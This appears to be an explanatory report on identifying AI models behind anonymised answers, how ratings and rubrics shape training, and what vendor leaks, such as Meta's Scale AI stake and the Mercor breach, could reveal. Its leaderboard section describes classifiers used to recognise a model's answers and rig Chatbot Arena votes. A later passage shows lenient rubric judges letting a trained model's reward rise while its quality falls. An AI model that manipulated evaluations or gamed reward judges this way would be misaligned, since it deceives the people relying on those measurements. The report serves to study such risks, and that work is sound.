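| Another model's one-paragraph summary of the answer | 58.1% |
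| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice is the strongest of these signals. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often wrote "according to" and "based on". Models also begin their responses differently, so a program given only the first word or word fragment could identify the model with about 50% accuracy. Formatting is a weaker signal for a program but easier for a person to see. ChatGPT tended to use headings and bold type, while Claude used plain lists.

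Some tasks leave a model little room for such habits. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested a classifier on eight models and 799 prompts. It identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On kinds of prompts it had not seen in training, it scored 95% for requests for an argument or advice, but only 36% for requests to rewrite a text and 39% for requests to combine several sources. Each of these three figures comes from just 40 prompts, but the gap is very large. The invented task with the two lease offers is closer to rewriting and combining sources, since most of a good answer would come from the attachments. Blinding should work better for that task than for a project in which people ask a chatbot for marriage advice.

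### Anonymous leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers, much as raters do. Researchers worried that a company could recognise its own model there and vote for it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested 22 models. For each prompt, it took 50 answers from one model and 50 from the others, and trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a similar classifier also worked on real answers from the site, but the paper tested only three models.

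Harmful requests were among the most revealing prompts, along with mathematics, programming and languages other than English. The harmful requests were revealing probably because labs train their models to refuse different things in different words. Google's raters had noticed such a difference when Claude refused a prompt that Gemini answered.

These results overstate what a rater could do, because the attacker chooses the prompt and collects dozens of labelled answers to it in advance. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested something closer to a rater's situation. Each program was given one answer from a target model and one from any of 11 others, and had to pick the target's. Random guessing would be right half the time. On prompts from the Arena, a program using word counts identified GPT-4o's answer 71% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4's 85% of the time. A language model that Cho and Kim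 trained for the task reached 91% and 95%.

Someone who can write prompts can identify a model more easily by asking it what it is. In the 2025 study of 22 models, seven each gave an identifying answer to "Who are you?" at least 92% of the time, although most gave only a family name such as Llama. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used the same question on unreleased test versions that labs had entered under invented names, and matched 64 of them to 10 companies. Another 14, with names such as "kiwi" and "dry_goods", remained unidentified.

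A lab can train a model not to state its name, but other questions may still identify it. For *Forty Questions* (2026), researchers asked ten models under code names more than 90 questions with one-word answers, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. The full set of questions identified all ten models, and the best 20 questions identified eight. Raters who only read answers to other people's prompts can't ask for a model's name or ask it these questions.

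### Whether people can do it

Telling a machine's writing from a person's is easier than telling one model's from another's. Chatbots share many habits, such as frequent use of the word "crucial", so a reader who knows these habits can recognise machine writing without knowing which model produced it.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge 300 English articles, half of them written by AI models. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did no better than chance on the first 60, flagging 57% of the machine-written articles as AI but also 52% of the human ones. Five people who often wrote with chatbots were much better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300. They could still recognise machine-written articles that had been paraphrased.

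But experience with older models did not always carry over to a new one. One of the five identified at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, then only 17% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI had just released. This person relied too heavily on signs of informality.

Most people are probably closer to the four inexperienced readers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants. The participants could not reliably distinguish texts by six models from texts by people, but they averaged about two judgements each, so few had any chance to practise. Raters read chatbots' answers for a living and should do better, although accuracy in this study fell after about 30 judgements in a row.

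The evidence on how well people can tell one model from another is anecdotal. Sun and colleagues tried it themselves with two models and were right 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their classifier was right at least 97% of the time on any pair.

Müller (2025), in *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?*, did better in a homemade game of matching answers to Grok-2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. He got 17 of 20 rounds right when he saw two answers from each model, then 13 of 20 when he saw only one from each. Guessing would have given him about three. He used cues such as the symbols a model puts around mathematical formulas and whether it says "I'm here to help". He was the only player and wrote the questions himself, but his score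 suggests that a person can learn the differences quickly by seeing which model wrote what. Blinded raters don't get that feedback at work, but they could practise on public chatbots.

Researchers do not seem to have published a controlled experiment in which raters had to name the model behind an answer. Surge AI came close when it had 490 raters compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations without knowing which was which. The raters explained their preferences at length, and Surge could have learned a good deal about blinding by also asking which model they thought they were reading.

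### Recognising a model that nobody has seen

A classifier can only choose among the models in its training data. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on data that excluded Grok and then tested it on Grok's answers, it attributed 83% of them to ChatGPT. Someone who used such a classifier on an unreleased model from a company it didn't cover would get a definite but wrong answer.

A company's earlier models may help raters recognise text from its newer ones. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on the three later versions. The best existing method was right more than 99% of the time on the oldest versions and 72% of the time on the later ones, where guessing would have scored 20%. Their own method, ATLAS, reached 84% on the later versions. It adapts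 a copy of a language model to each family's older texts, then checks which copy is most likely to have produced the new text. When the subject matter also differed from that of the training texts, the best existing method fell to 65% and ATLAS to 74%.

By late 2026 a rater could use an ordinary chatbot to recognise a model from its text, without building a special tool. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces each, then asked other models who had written them, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and for 35% of the rest. The slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 also recognised the maker of two models released after it, so it could not have learned their style from labelled samples.

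The chatbots' explanations mentioned details that a rater could look for too. GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes and treats opposing views charitably. Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and gives the people it invents common names.

Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same lab. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised families fairly well but exact versions at most 26% of the time. A rater who pasted an unreleased Gemini's answer into Claude would therefore probably learn that Google made the model, but not that it was new. To suspect it was new, the rater would need evidence other than style, such as an ability that Google's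 public models lack.

Distillation can lead even a good detector to attribute a text to the wrong company. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic has accused both Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs. A rater who noticed Claude's style in an answer might conclude that the client was comparing its model with Claude, when the answer came from a model trained on Claude's outputs.

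Pasting the answer into a chatbot also breaks the confidentiality agreement and gives the text to the chatbot's owner. Some raters would do it anyway, as the retail specialist at Mercor did with her prompts.

### Hiding a model's style

Labs can make recognition harder by changing the answers before raters see them, but raters then judge something other than what the model wrote.

Filtering out names takes little effort, and Chatbot Arena already discards votes on answers that state the model's identity. But a filter for statements such as "I am Claude" can hide a flaw, because a lab would want raters to mark down its own model for an answer that names another company as its maker.

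When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, their classifier's accuracy at identifying them fell only from 96% to 91%. Removing formatting may hinder people more, because they notice headings before they notice how often a model writes "overall". VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that the developer of a public blind test told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

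Removing formatting also removes part of what users like or dislike. Surge's raters complained that both models sounded like a self-help pamphlet when they answered personal troubles with bulleted lists. They also praised GPT-4o's emojis for making it feel more natural, and preferred it overall by 48% to 43%. If Surge had stripped the lists and emojis, the results would have left out some of the reasons for this preference, and the preference itself might have changed.

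Paraphrasing a text hides which model wrote it better than translating it into another language and back. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier that recognised seven models 98.7% of the time was still right 96.7% of the time after the texts were translated and back-translated. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% when another model had paraphrased the texts, and to 29.0% when that model had rewritten them in a different style. Guessing would have scored 14%. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 91% of the time on paraphrased answers, but they had trained it on paraphrased answers. An outsider who knew which paraphraser a lab used could train a classifier the same way, using paraphrased answers from public models.

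Paraphrasing answers may be acceptable if raters only check facts and the paraphraser doesn't add or remove errors. It would ruin a project like Lily, where raters judge warmth and condescension, because they would be judging the paraphraser's tone. If the lab trained a scoring model on their choices, that model would learn from paraphrased answers but have to score unparaphrased ones.

A lab can instead have its model play a character. In *Forty Questions*, telling models that they were "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered identification by 9 to 16 percentage points. But a model told to be friendly may also be rated friendlier than the version that users will get.

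Randomising the order of the answers in each task doesn't change their text, but it stops a rater from using the answers' positions to combine guesses across tasks. Suppose a rater can tell two models apart 65% of the time, and answer A comes from the same model in all 25 tasks of a batch. If the rater's mistakes are independent, a majority of the 25 guesses will be right about 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the rater may repeat the same mistake. If the lab shuffles the answers, as Surge did, the rater has to identify the model anew in each task.

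## Experiments on what ratings and rubrics reveal about training

A rater who has worked out which models wrote two answers still doesn't know how the lab uses the rater's choice between them. Academics, vendors and some labs have published the usual methods. Experiments on open data also show how much an outsider could infer from a file of ratings, and how much it could improve another company's model.

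### From a rating to a change in the model

When a lab trains a scoring model on side-by-side comparisons, it usually applies the Bradley-Terry formula to single answers, as WebDev Arena does to whole models. On the scale that labs use for this, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the scoring model gives 1.2 to the accurate answer about the bakery's leases and 0.4 to the one with the invented clause. The formula predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose the accurate answer. If the rater chooses it, training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chooses the other answer, training narrows the gap by more than twice as much, because the prediction was further off.

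There are several ways to train the chatbot on these scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind, in which the chatbot writes two answers and the scoring model estimates each one's chance of winning. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its chance exceeds one half, so the accurate lease answer gets a push of 0.19 and the other gets −0.19. A further term keeps the chatbot from changing too much at once.

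Rubrics lead to a reward more directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, had a language model check an answer against each criterion and then calculated

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

With the weights they used, an invented rubric for the two leases might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
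|---|---|---|---|
| Names the cheaper lease (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Includes the rent increase in year three (important) | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Sets out the costs in a table (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids inventing clauses (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

Answer A scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90, and answer B scores 1.3 / 2.9, or 0.45. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the Scale AI study), and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

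The person who wrote this rubric couldn't tell from it how the client calculates the reward. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives Surge AI's formula, which allows criteria that only subtract from the reward. If the first three criteria count equally and an invented clause costs half a point, answer A gets 0.67 and answer B gets 0.17. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of an answer's overall quality instead of adding up points, much as some exam boards do with right and wrong answers. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than one trained in the ordinary way. This small gain came from the calculation rather than from better rubrics.

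### Recovering the rules behind a file of choices

Someone who steals preference data may not have the guide that raters followed. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model can work out the rules from the raters' choices alone. The model reads each pair of answers, along with which one won, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar rules, checks how many choices each one predicts, and keeps the best few. The paper tests the resulting list by having a language model try to reproduce the original choices with only the list as guidance.

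The researchers first invented three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. From 30 pairs, ten for each rule, the method found rules that let a model reproduce 87% of the choices on average, compared with 38% without them. It did about as well with rules that favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers (92%) and with the reverse of those rules (84%). A run on 30 pairs cost about five cents. Because the rules were tested on the same pairs they were derived from, these results show that the method can describe a small set of choices but not whether it can predict new ones.

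In a harder test on real ratings, the researchers used 65 comparisons from a public dataset to find the rules and another 65 to check them. On the original choices, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the rules (68%) than without them (73%), because its choices already matched most of the raters' preferences. When the researchers reversed every choice, so that the less popular answer won, the rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27% to 66%. A rival would therefore gain little by recovering rules that every lab follows, but more if the client wanted something unusual.

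This method is less useful to raters than to thieves, because a rater has already read the guide and a list derived from one person's choices reflects both that person's taste and the client's wishes. Findeis and colleagues tried it on two Chatbot Arena visitors who had made only 9 and 12 choices. The rules derived from each visitor's choices reproduced those choices better than the other visitor's rules did, but only by little more than one choice per person.

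In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used much larger files. Their method represents the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then describes each difference using, on average, four of 32 features. A language model names the features from examples, and a statistical model estimates how much each one raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

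Across seven public datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a purpose-trained scoring model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some raters had explained why they chose an answer. At least one of the four features matched the rater's explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. The method recovers a good part of what raters care about, but far from all of it.

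A competitor would look for some of these findings. In a dataset that Anthropic published, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. On LMArena's site, where visitors judge answers without a guide, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. A lab that trained on both datasets without checking them would give its model conflicting signals about whether to refuse.

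Pairs of answers can be informative even without the raters' choices. In one dataset of answers from 21 models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In another, one model wrote all the answers under an instruction to express diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended environmentally friendly options. A thief might infer from such differences how a lab produces its answers, which is algorithmic information. But Movva and colleagues already knew how both datasets were made, and someone who didn't could easily guess wrong.

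The choices can also fit a rule that nobody meant to follow. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student liked Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley-Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. Chatbot answers differ in so many ways that 15 named qualities captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for similar lists of qualities for films, wines and moral dilemmas.

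Findeis and colleagues also ran into this problem. Half of their runs on the original choices produced a rule favouring wordy or redundant answers, which the raters probably hadn't followed consciously. A competitor that mistook such a rule for the client's policy would copy a bias that the client may have been trying to remove. The tools are improving, and *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) found more coherent patterns in public preference data than Movva and colleagues did. Still, none of these methods captures correctness well. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and programming questions for that reason, and labs spend heavily on both.

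### How few examples can improve a model

A leak of even a thousand training examples could matter, because a model can learn a lot from that few. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that in 2023 a project called LIMA trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and answers and got a capable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) summarises work from 2024 that found about 100 examples were enough to teach a model the desired format and style, while its reasoning kept improving with more.

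This is because a model has learned most of what it knows before this stage. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a strong reasoning model trained on 1,000 hard and varied questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions brought no substantial further gain. A thief who already has a good model to train may therefore gain nearly as much from a thousand well-chosen examples as from the whole archive.

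Rubric-based training now gives similar results. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a model about 60 times larger that had not had this training. The smaller model also improved by 8 to 10 points on two tests designed by other organisations. These figures come from a single training run, and Surge sells expert rubrics, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

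Surge later trained a much larger open model, Kimi-K2.7, on 1,465 tasks about long professional documents, such as insurance policies and wiring diagrams (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*). On 100 new tasks, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the public leaderboard at the time, 30.7%. A company with an open model and these tasks could thus have closed about two thirds of the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol in this kind of work.

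Smaller or less varied sets can have much less effect. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with seven or so criteria each, and the model's average score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. Adding data doesn't reliably help either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared 1,449 training methods that AI agents had devised to correct faults such as hallucination and social bias. For most of the faults, the methods with better scores had not used more data. The methods also differed in other ways, so more data might still have helped an individual method.

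One rater could not assemble a set like Surge's from their own work. If each task and its rubric took ten hours, as some rubric writers report, a set of 1,465 would take 14,650 hours and cost about $730,000 at $50 an hour. A person working 20 hours a week would need 14 years. In one year they could write about 100, perhaps enough to teach another model the client's preferred style but not to make it much better at reading wiring diagrams. The vendor has the full set, as would anyone who copied its files.

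A rival also has cheaper ways to get rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared rubrics written by doctors with rubrics that a language model wrote after reading a good reference answer, or golden output. On OpenAI's medical benchmark, models scored 34.8% when trained on the doctors' rubrics and 35.9% when trained on the machine-written ones. The score was only 32.0% when the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers. This suggests that golden outputs are more valuable to steal than rubrics, since a thief who has them can generate the rubrics. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues cite research that found human rubrics about 27 points more accurate than generated ones. But Scale AI also sells human rubrics, so Gunjal's result runs against the company's commercial interest.

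*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had models research each question before writing its rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed others trained on roughly ten times as many. Free rubrics are also plentiful. *HarnessRL* (2026) assembled 8,600 training tasks with 110,606 criteria from five public sources. Stolen rubrics are therefore most useful in fields that public collections cover badly, or for tasks whose right answer only a specialist knows.

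The thief's model may learn nothing even from a good rubric. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that all or none of them meet doesn't favour any answer. *RuACT* (2026) found that criteria failed to distinguish between answers in this way in 61% of the cases it examined. To avoid this, Surge's writers test tasks on current models and adjust their difficulty. But a weaker rival's model might fail every criterion of a rubric meant for a leading lab, and a strong rival's model might meet them all after a year of progress.

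### What 200 comparisons can show, and what 60,000 can

Ratings are also a measurement of how good a model is, and here the number of comparisons matters a great deal. Suppose a rater sees 200 comparisons between an unreleased model and a competitor's, and the unreleased model wins 60% of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n comparisons is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the margin is 6.8 points, so the true win rate probably lies between 53% and 67%. The rater can be fairly sure that the unreleased model is better, but not by how much. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. Someone with 1,729 comparisons, the number of rewrites in the Bulba spreadsheet, would have a margin of 2.3 points.

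A vendor with 300 raters who each complete 200 comparisons has 60,000 comparisons in total, enough to estimate the model's overall win rate to within 0.4 points. If the prompts cover 50 subjects equally, the vendor has 1,200 comparisons per subject and knows each win rate to within about 3 points. It could see, for example, that the model wins 70% of the time on tax and 45% on chemistry. A single rater has only four comparisons per subject and could learn almost nothing about these differences.

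The difference is just as large when the lab sends a new version. If the win rate rises from 60% to 63%, a rater who has judged 200 comparisons of each version can't detect the improvement, because they can measure the change only to within 9.5 points. The vendor, with 60,000 comparisons of each, can measure it to within about half a point. The vendor could follow the lab's progress from batch to batch, which may be the best evidence anyone outside the lab has of when a release is likely.

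Blinding weakens both measurements. If the lab shuffles the answers and a rater recognises the models correctly only 65% of the time, a true win rate of 60% will look like 53%. With 200 comparisons, the rater couldn't distinguish that from a tie. The vendor has the same difficulty unless the lab tells it which model wrote each answer, though it can run a classifier over the answers to guess.

Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent and are a fair sample of the prompts one cares about. Labs often choose prompts because their model does badly on them. The 100 tasks on which Surge tested Kimi came from a benchmark that includes only tasks at least two leading models had failed. If a lab sends its raters only the hardest prompts, a model that wins 60% of those might win 80% in ordinary use, and collecting 60,000 comparisons would make the 60% figure more precise without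 correcting it. A single rater's preferences cause a similar error, because someone who always favours the shorter answer will still do so after 2,000 comparisons. A vendor can reduce this error by averaging over many people's tastes.

### What a rating task can't show

A rating screen doesn't show a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use them), the training code or the computing budget. It also doesn't show the data mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text and task the lab trains on. A rater may know that the lab is buying chemistry questions, but not whether they will make up a tenth of the training data or a thousandth.

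Surge's work on Kimi makes it possible to compare a full method with what a contributor could know of it, because Mehta, Ritchie and Chen published both the results and much of the recipe:

| Part of the method | What a rubric writer could know |
|---|---|
| 1,465 tasks from ten professional fields | Their own tasks, and perhaps some colleagues' |
| Severity labels that make a main criterion worth 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 | The labels, but probably not the numbers |
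| GPT-5.4 Mini as judge of every criterion | That a model does the judging, if they test their wording on one |
| One round of training on 600 tasks, then two on the other 865 | Nothing |
| 64 H200 processors, and a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed | Nothing |

The order of training made a large difference. In the first round, Kimi answered each task and then compared its wording with what it would have written after reading feedback on an earlier attempt. This raised the share of perfect answers only from 11% to 13%. The second round, which used rubric rewards, raised it to 24.5%. The third round repeated the second with the same tasks and settings. On a separate test of 220 office tasks, the number that earned no credit fell from 29 to 10, but the number that earned at least 90% of the points also fell, from 72 to 53. Someone who stole all the tasks would therefore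 still have had to find out when to stop training.

A poor choice of judge can make rubrics useless. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a medical rubric that required a chatbot to ask where the patient lived. The chatbot only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway. To see how common such errors were, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and removed the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 70%. When they trained a model with these judges, its reward rose, but it met fewer of the criteria according to stricter judges. A rival lab that used stolen rubrics with a lenient judge could therefore make its model worse while its scores rose.

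The usefulness of preference data also depends on which model produced the answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that comparisons of other models' answers are more useful early in preference training, but that a model later learns more from comparisons of its own answers. A stolen file contains no answers from the thief's own model, so it could replace the early part of a rating programme but not the later part.

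The clearest measure of how much the training algorithm matters comes from Asghari and colleagues, who trained versions of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on the same pool of prompts but with different algorithms. The older algorithm collects all its ratings on answers from the original model and then trains once. The new one updates the model after every 64 choices and uses uncertainty about the scores to select which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new algorithm matched the older one's results with 200,000. Google DeepMind's further projection, that a million choices could match a billion, goes far beyond the data. The choices also came from a scoring model based on Gemini instead of human raters, who may be less consistent.

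A rater working under either algorithm would see two answers and a button. The rater might notice that the answers changed from week to week, but would not see how the algorithm selected them. Google DeepMind published the main ideas but withheld the details needed to reproduce the results, evidently because it thought those details were worth keeping secret.

If the tenfold saving holds with real raters, a lab that knows the method and buys 20,000 ratings would do as well as one that steals 200,000 and trains in the older way. Stolen data would still be useful, because Scale AI and Surge have published methods that a competent team could apply to it. The thief would improve its own model at the tasks the data covers, but would not learn how the client had trained the model the data was meant for. A single rater can pass on much less, usually some examples and the rules for judging them.

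## How labs reacted when a shared vendor was bought or breached

Labs rarely discuss how much a shared vendor could reveal, but they have twice had to decide quickly how much they trusted one. In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which also worked for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, whose clients included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI

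Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the stake gave Meta no votes, and only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to join Meta. One of them was Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, who went to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence" but stayed on Scale's board. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reports that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not controlled Scale's votes before, so one of Meta's most senior employees would have votes at Scale.

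Google reacted within days of Meta's deal with Scale AI. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale, wanted to leave all its key contracts, and had talked that week to several of Scale's competitors about taking over the work (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025, republished by Ada Derana). Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and one source said xAI was looking to leave.

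The sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and road map. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products so that its workers could label data for them. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. A single annotation could cost as much as $100, and even at that price the budget would have covered two million. Anyone who could read all of those annotations and their instructions would learn far more about Gemini's weaknesses than they could from the few Bard manuals that Scale had left open.

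Scale tried to reassure its customers on 18 June. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would not get access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. They also said that Scale kept each customer's data separate, that Wang would take no part in daily operations, and that directors would stay out of matters where they had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, repeated in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no "preferential access".

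These promises covered files and meetings, but not what Wang and the executives who followed him already knew. Ruben Mayer, for example, had been Scale's senior vice-president for generative AI products and operations before he went to Meta. Wang and the others still had a duty of confidentiality, but nobody outside Meta could check whether Wang was relying on what he had learned from Google's orders when he decided what data Meta should buy, and he might not have been sure himself.

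About a week after the promise to keep customers' data separate, Business Insider revealed that outsiders could open 85 of Scale's files. They could also edit some of them, Ticong notes. Google's information had therefore been poorly protected at Scale before Meta bought its stake. Google planned to leave before the report came out, so the open files can't explain that plan unless Google had already discovered the links.

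### Secrecy, quality and price

OpenAI also left Scale that month, but fear of Meta was probably not the main reason. Just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company intended to keep working with Scale and didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" because of acquisitions. Days later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending the work, citing a company spokesperson. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that over the previous 6 to 12 months OpenAI had found it needed more expertise than Scale could offer. OpenAI had a motive to give this explanation, since it would not have wanted to look afraid of Meta, but Reuters had already heard from its own sources that OpenAI had pulled back months earlier.

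Some customers would probably have left Scale over the quality of its data even if Meta had never bought a share. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers in Meta's own TBD Labs considered Scale's data low in quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor (republished by Villpress as *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*). Unlike Scale's other customers, Meta had no reason to fear that Scale would pass its secrets to Meta.

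Google's decision is harder to explain by quality or price. Google had been spreading its work among more vendors for over a year, but unnamed sources said it spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and had planned to spend a third more in 2025. A dissatisfied customer would be unlikely to plan that, and neither Scale's prices nor its quality changed in the week of the deal. The timing strongly suggests that Google wanted to leave because of Scale's new owner.

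Google could have objected to Meta's stake in Scale even if it trusted Scale to keep every secret. Meta would own 49% of any profit Scale made from Google's orders. Meta had also announced it would "deepen" its work with Scale, so other customers might have had to wait for the best raters.

*Buying from a Competitor*, an economic model, adds another reason. In the model, a firm can buy an input from a competitor or a third party, and must invest in improving that input to innovate. The supplier learns from this investment how to make a better input. Buying from the competitor raises the firm's short-term profits because it softens price competition, but it can lower long-term profits because the firm may stop investing in improvements that also help its competitor. The time Google spent teaching Scale's raters to judge legal answers would have given Meta better raters too, even if the raters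 never mentioned Google's instructions.

Even if secrecy was Google's only reason, its departure doesn't show that the secrets were worth a great deal. A lab gains by leaving if

(chance that the new owner learns the secrets) × (damage if it does) > (cost of switching vendors).

Suppose switching would have cost Google $20 million, a tenth of its planned spending. If Google thought there was a 5% chance that Meta would learn its secrets, leaving made sense only if the damage would exceed $400 million, but at a 50% chance that threshold dropped to $40 million. The real cost of switching may have been lower, since Reuters' sources said labelling contracts let Google move quickly.

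Scale's competitors were eager for the work. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that demand for the vendor Handshake's services tripled overnight, according to its chief executive, Garrett Lord. Lord said that labs don't want other labs to discover what data they use to improve their models, and compared this to a carmaker not wanting competitors in its factory. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, told Reuters that neutrality was now essential. Both were advertising their own companies as neutral, but Turing works with all the major AI companies, so a lab that moved there from Scale would still share a vendor with its competitors. Labs apparently accept sharing a vendor as long as no competitor owns it.

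A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). In a memo, Droege mainly blamed hiring too quickly, but also mentioned "shifts in market demand" (OODA Loop, *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*). In July 2026 Scale appointed Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, chief executive. By then, it expected that within 18 months it would earn more from selling AI applications to businesses than from data (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*).

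The labs may not have left for good. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, writes that Meta's competitors "paused" their business with Scale. He describes the team that lost jobs in December 2026 as serving labs including OpenAI and Google. Noyb's complaints in October also named both as customers. Either account may rest on an old client list. If Google did return, it presumably decided it could keep its most sensitive projects away from Scale.

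### The attack on Mercor

Mercor's attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that programs use to send requests to different companies' AI models. The Next Web reports that someone had planted malicious code in a version of it. Other companies used the library too, so one attacker could use it to enter several vendors.

The evidence that the thieves took personal data is stronger than the evidence that they took the labs' training methods. A class action filed within weeks concerned more than 40,000 people. Claims about what else was taken come largely from the people trying to sell it, reportedly for $1 million, who had a reason to exaggerate. At least some information about clients seems to have leaked, because the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly used naming details from the breach.

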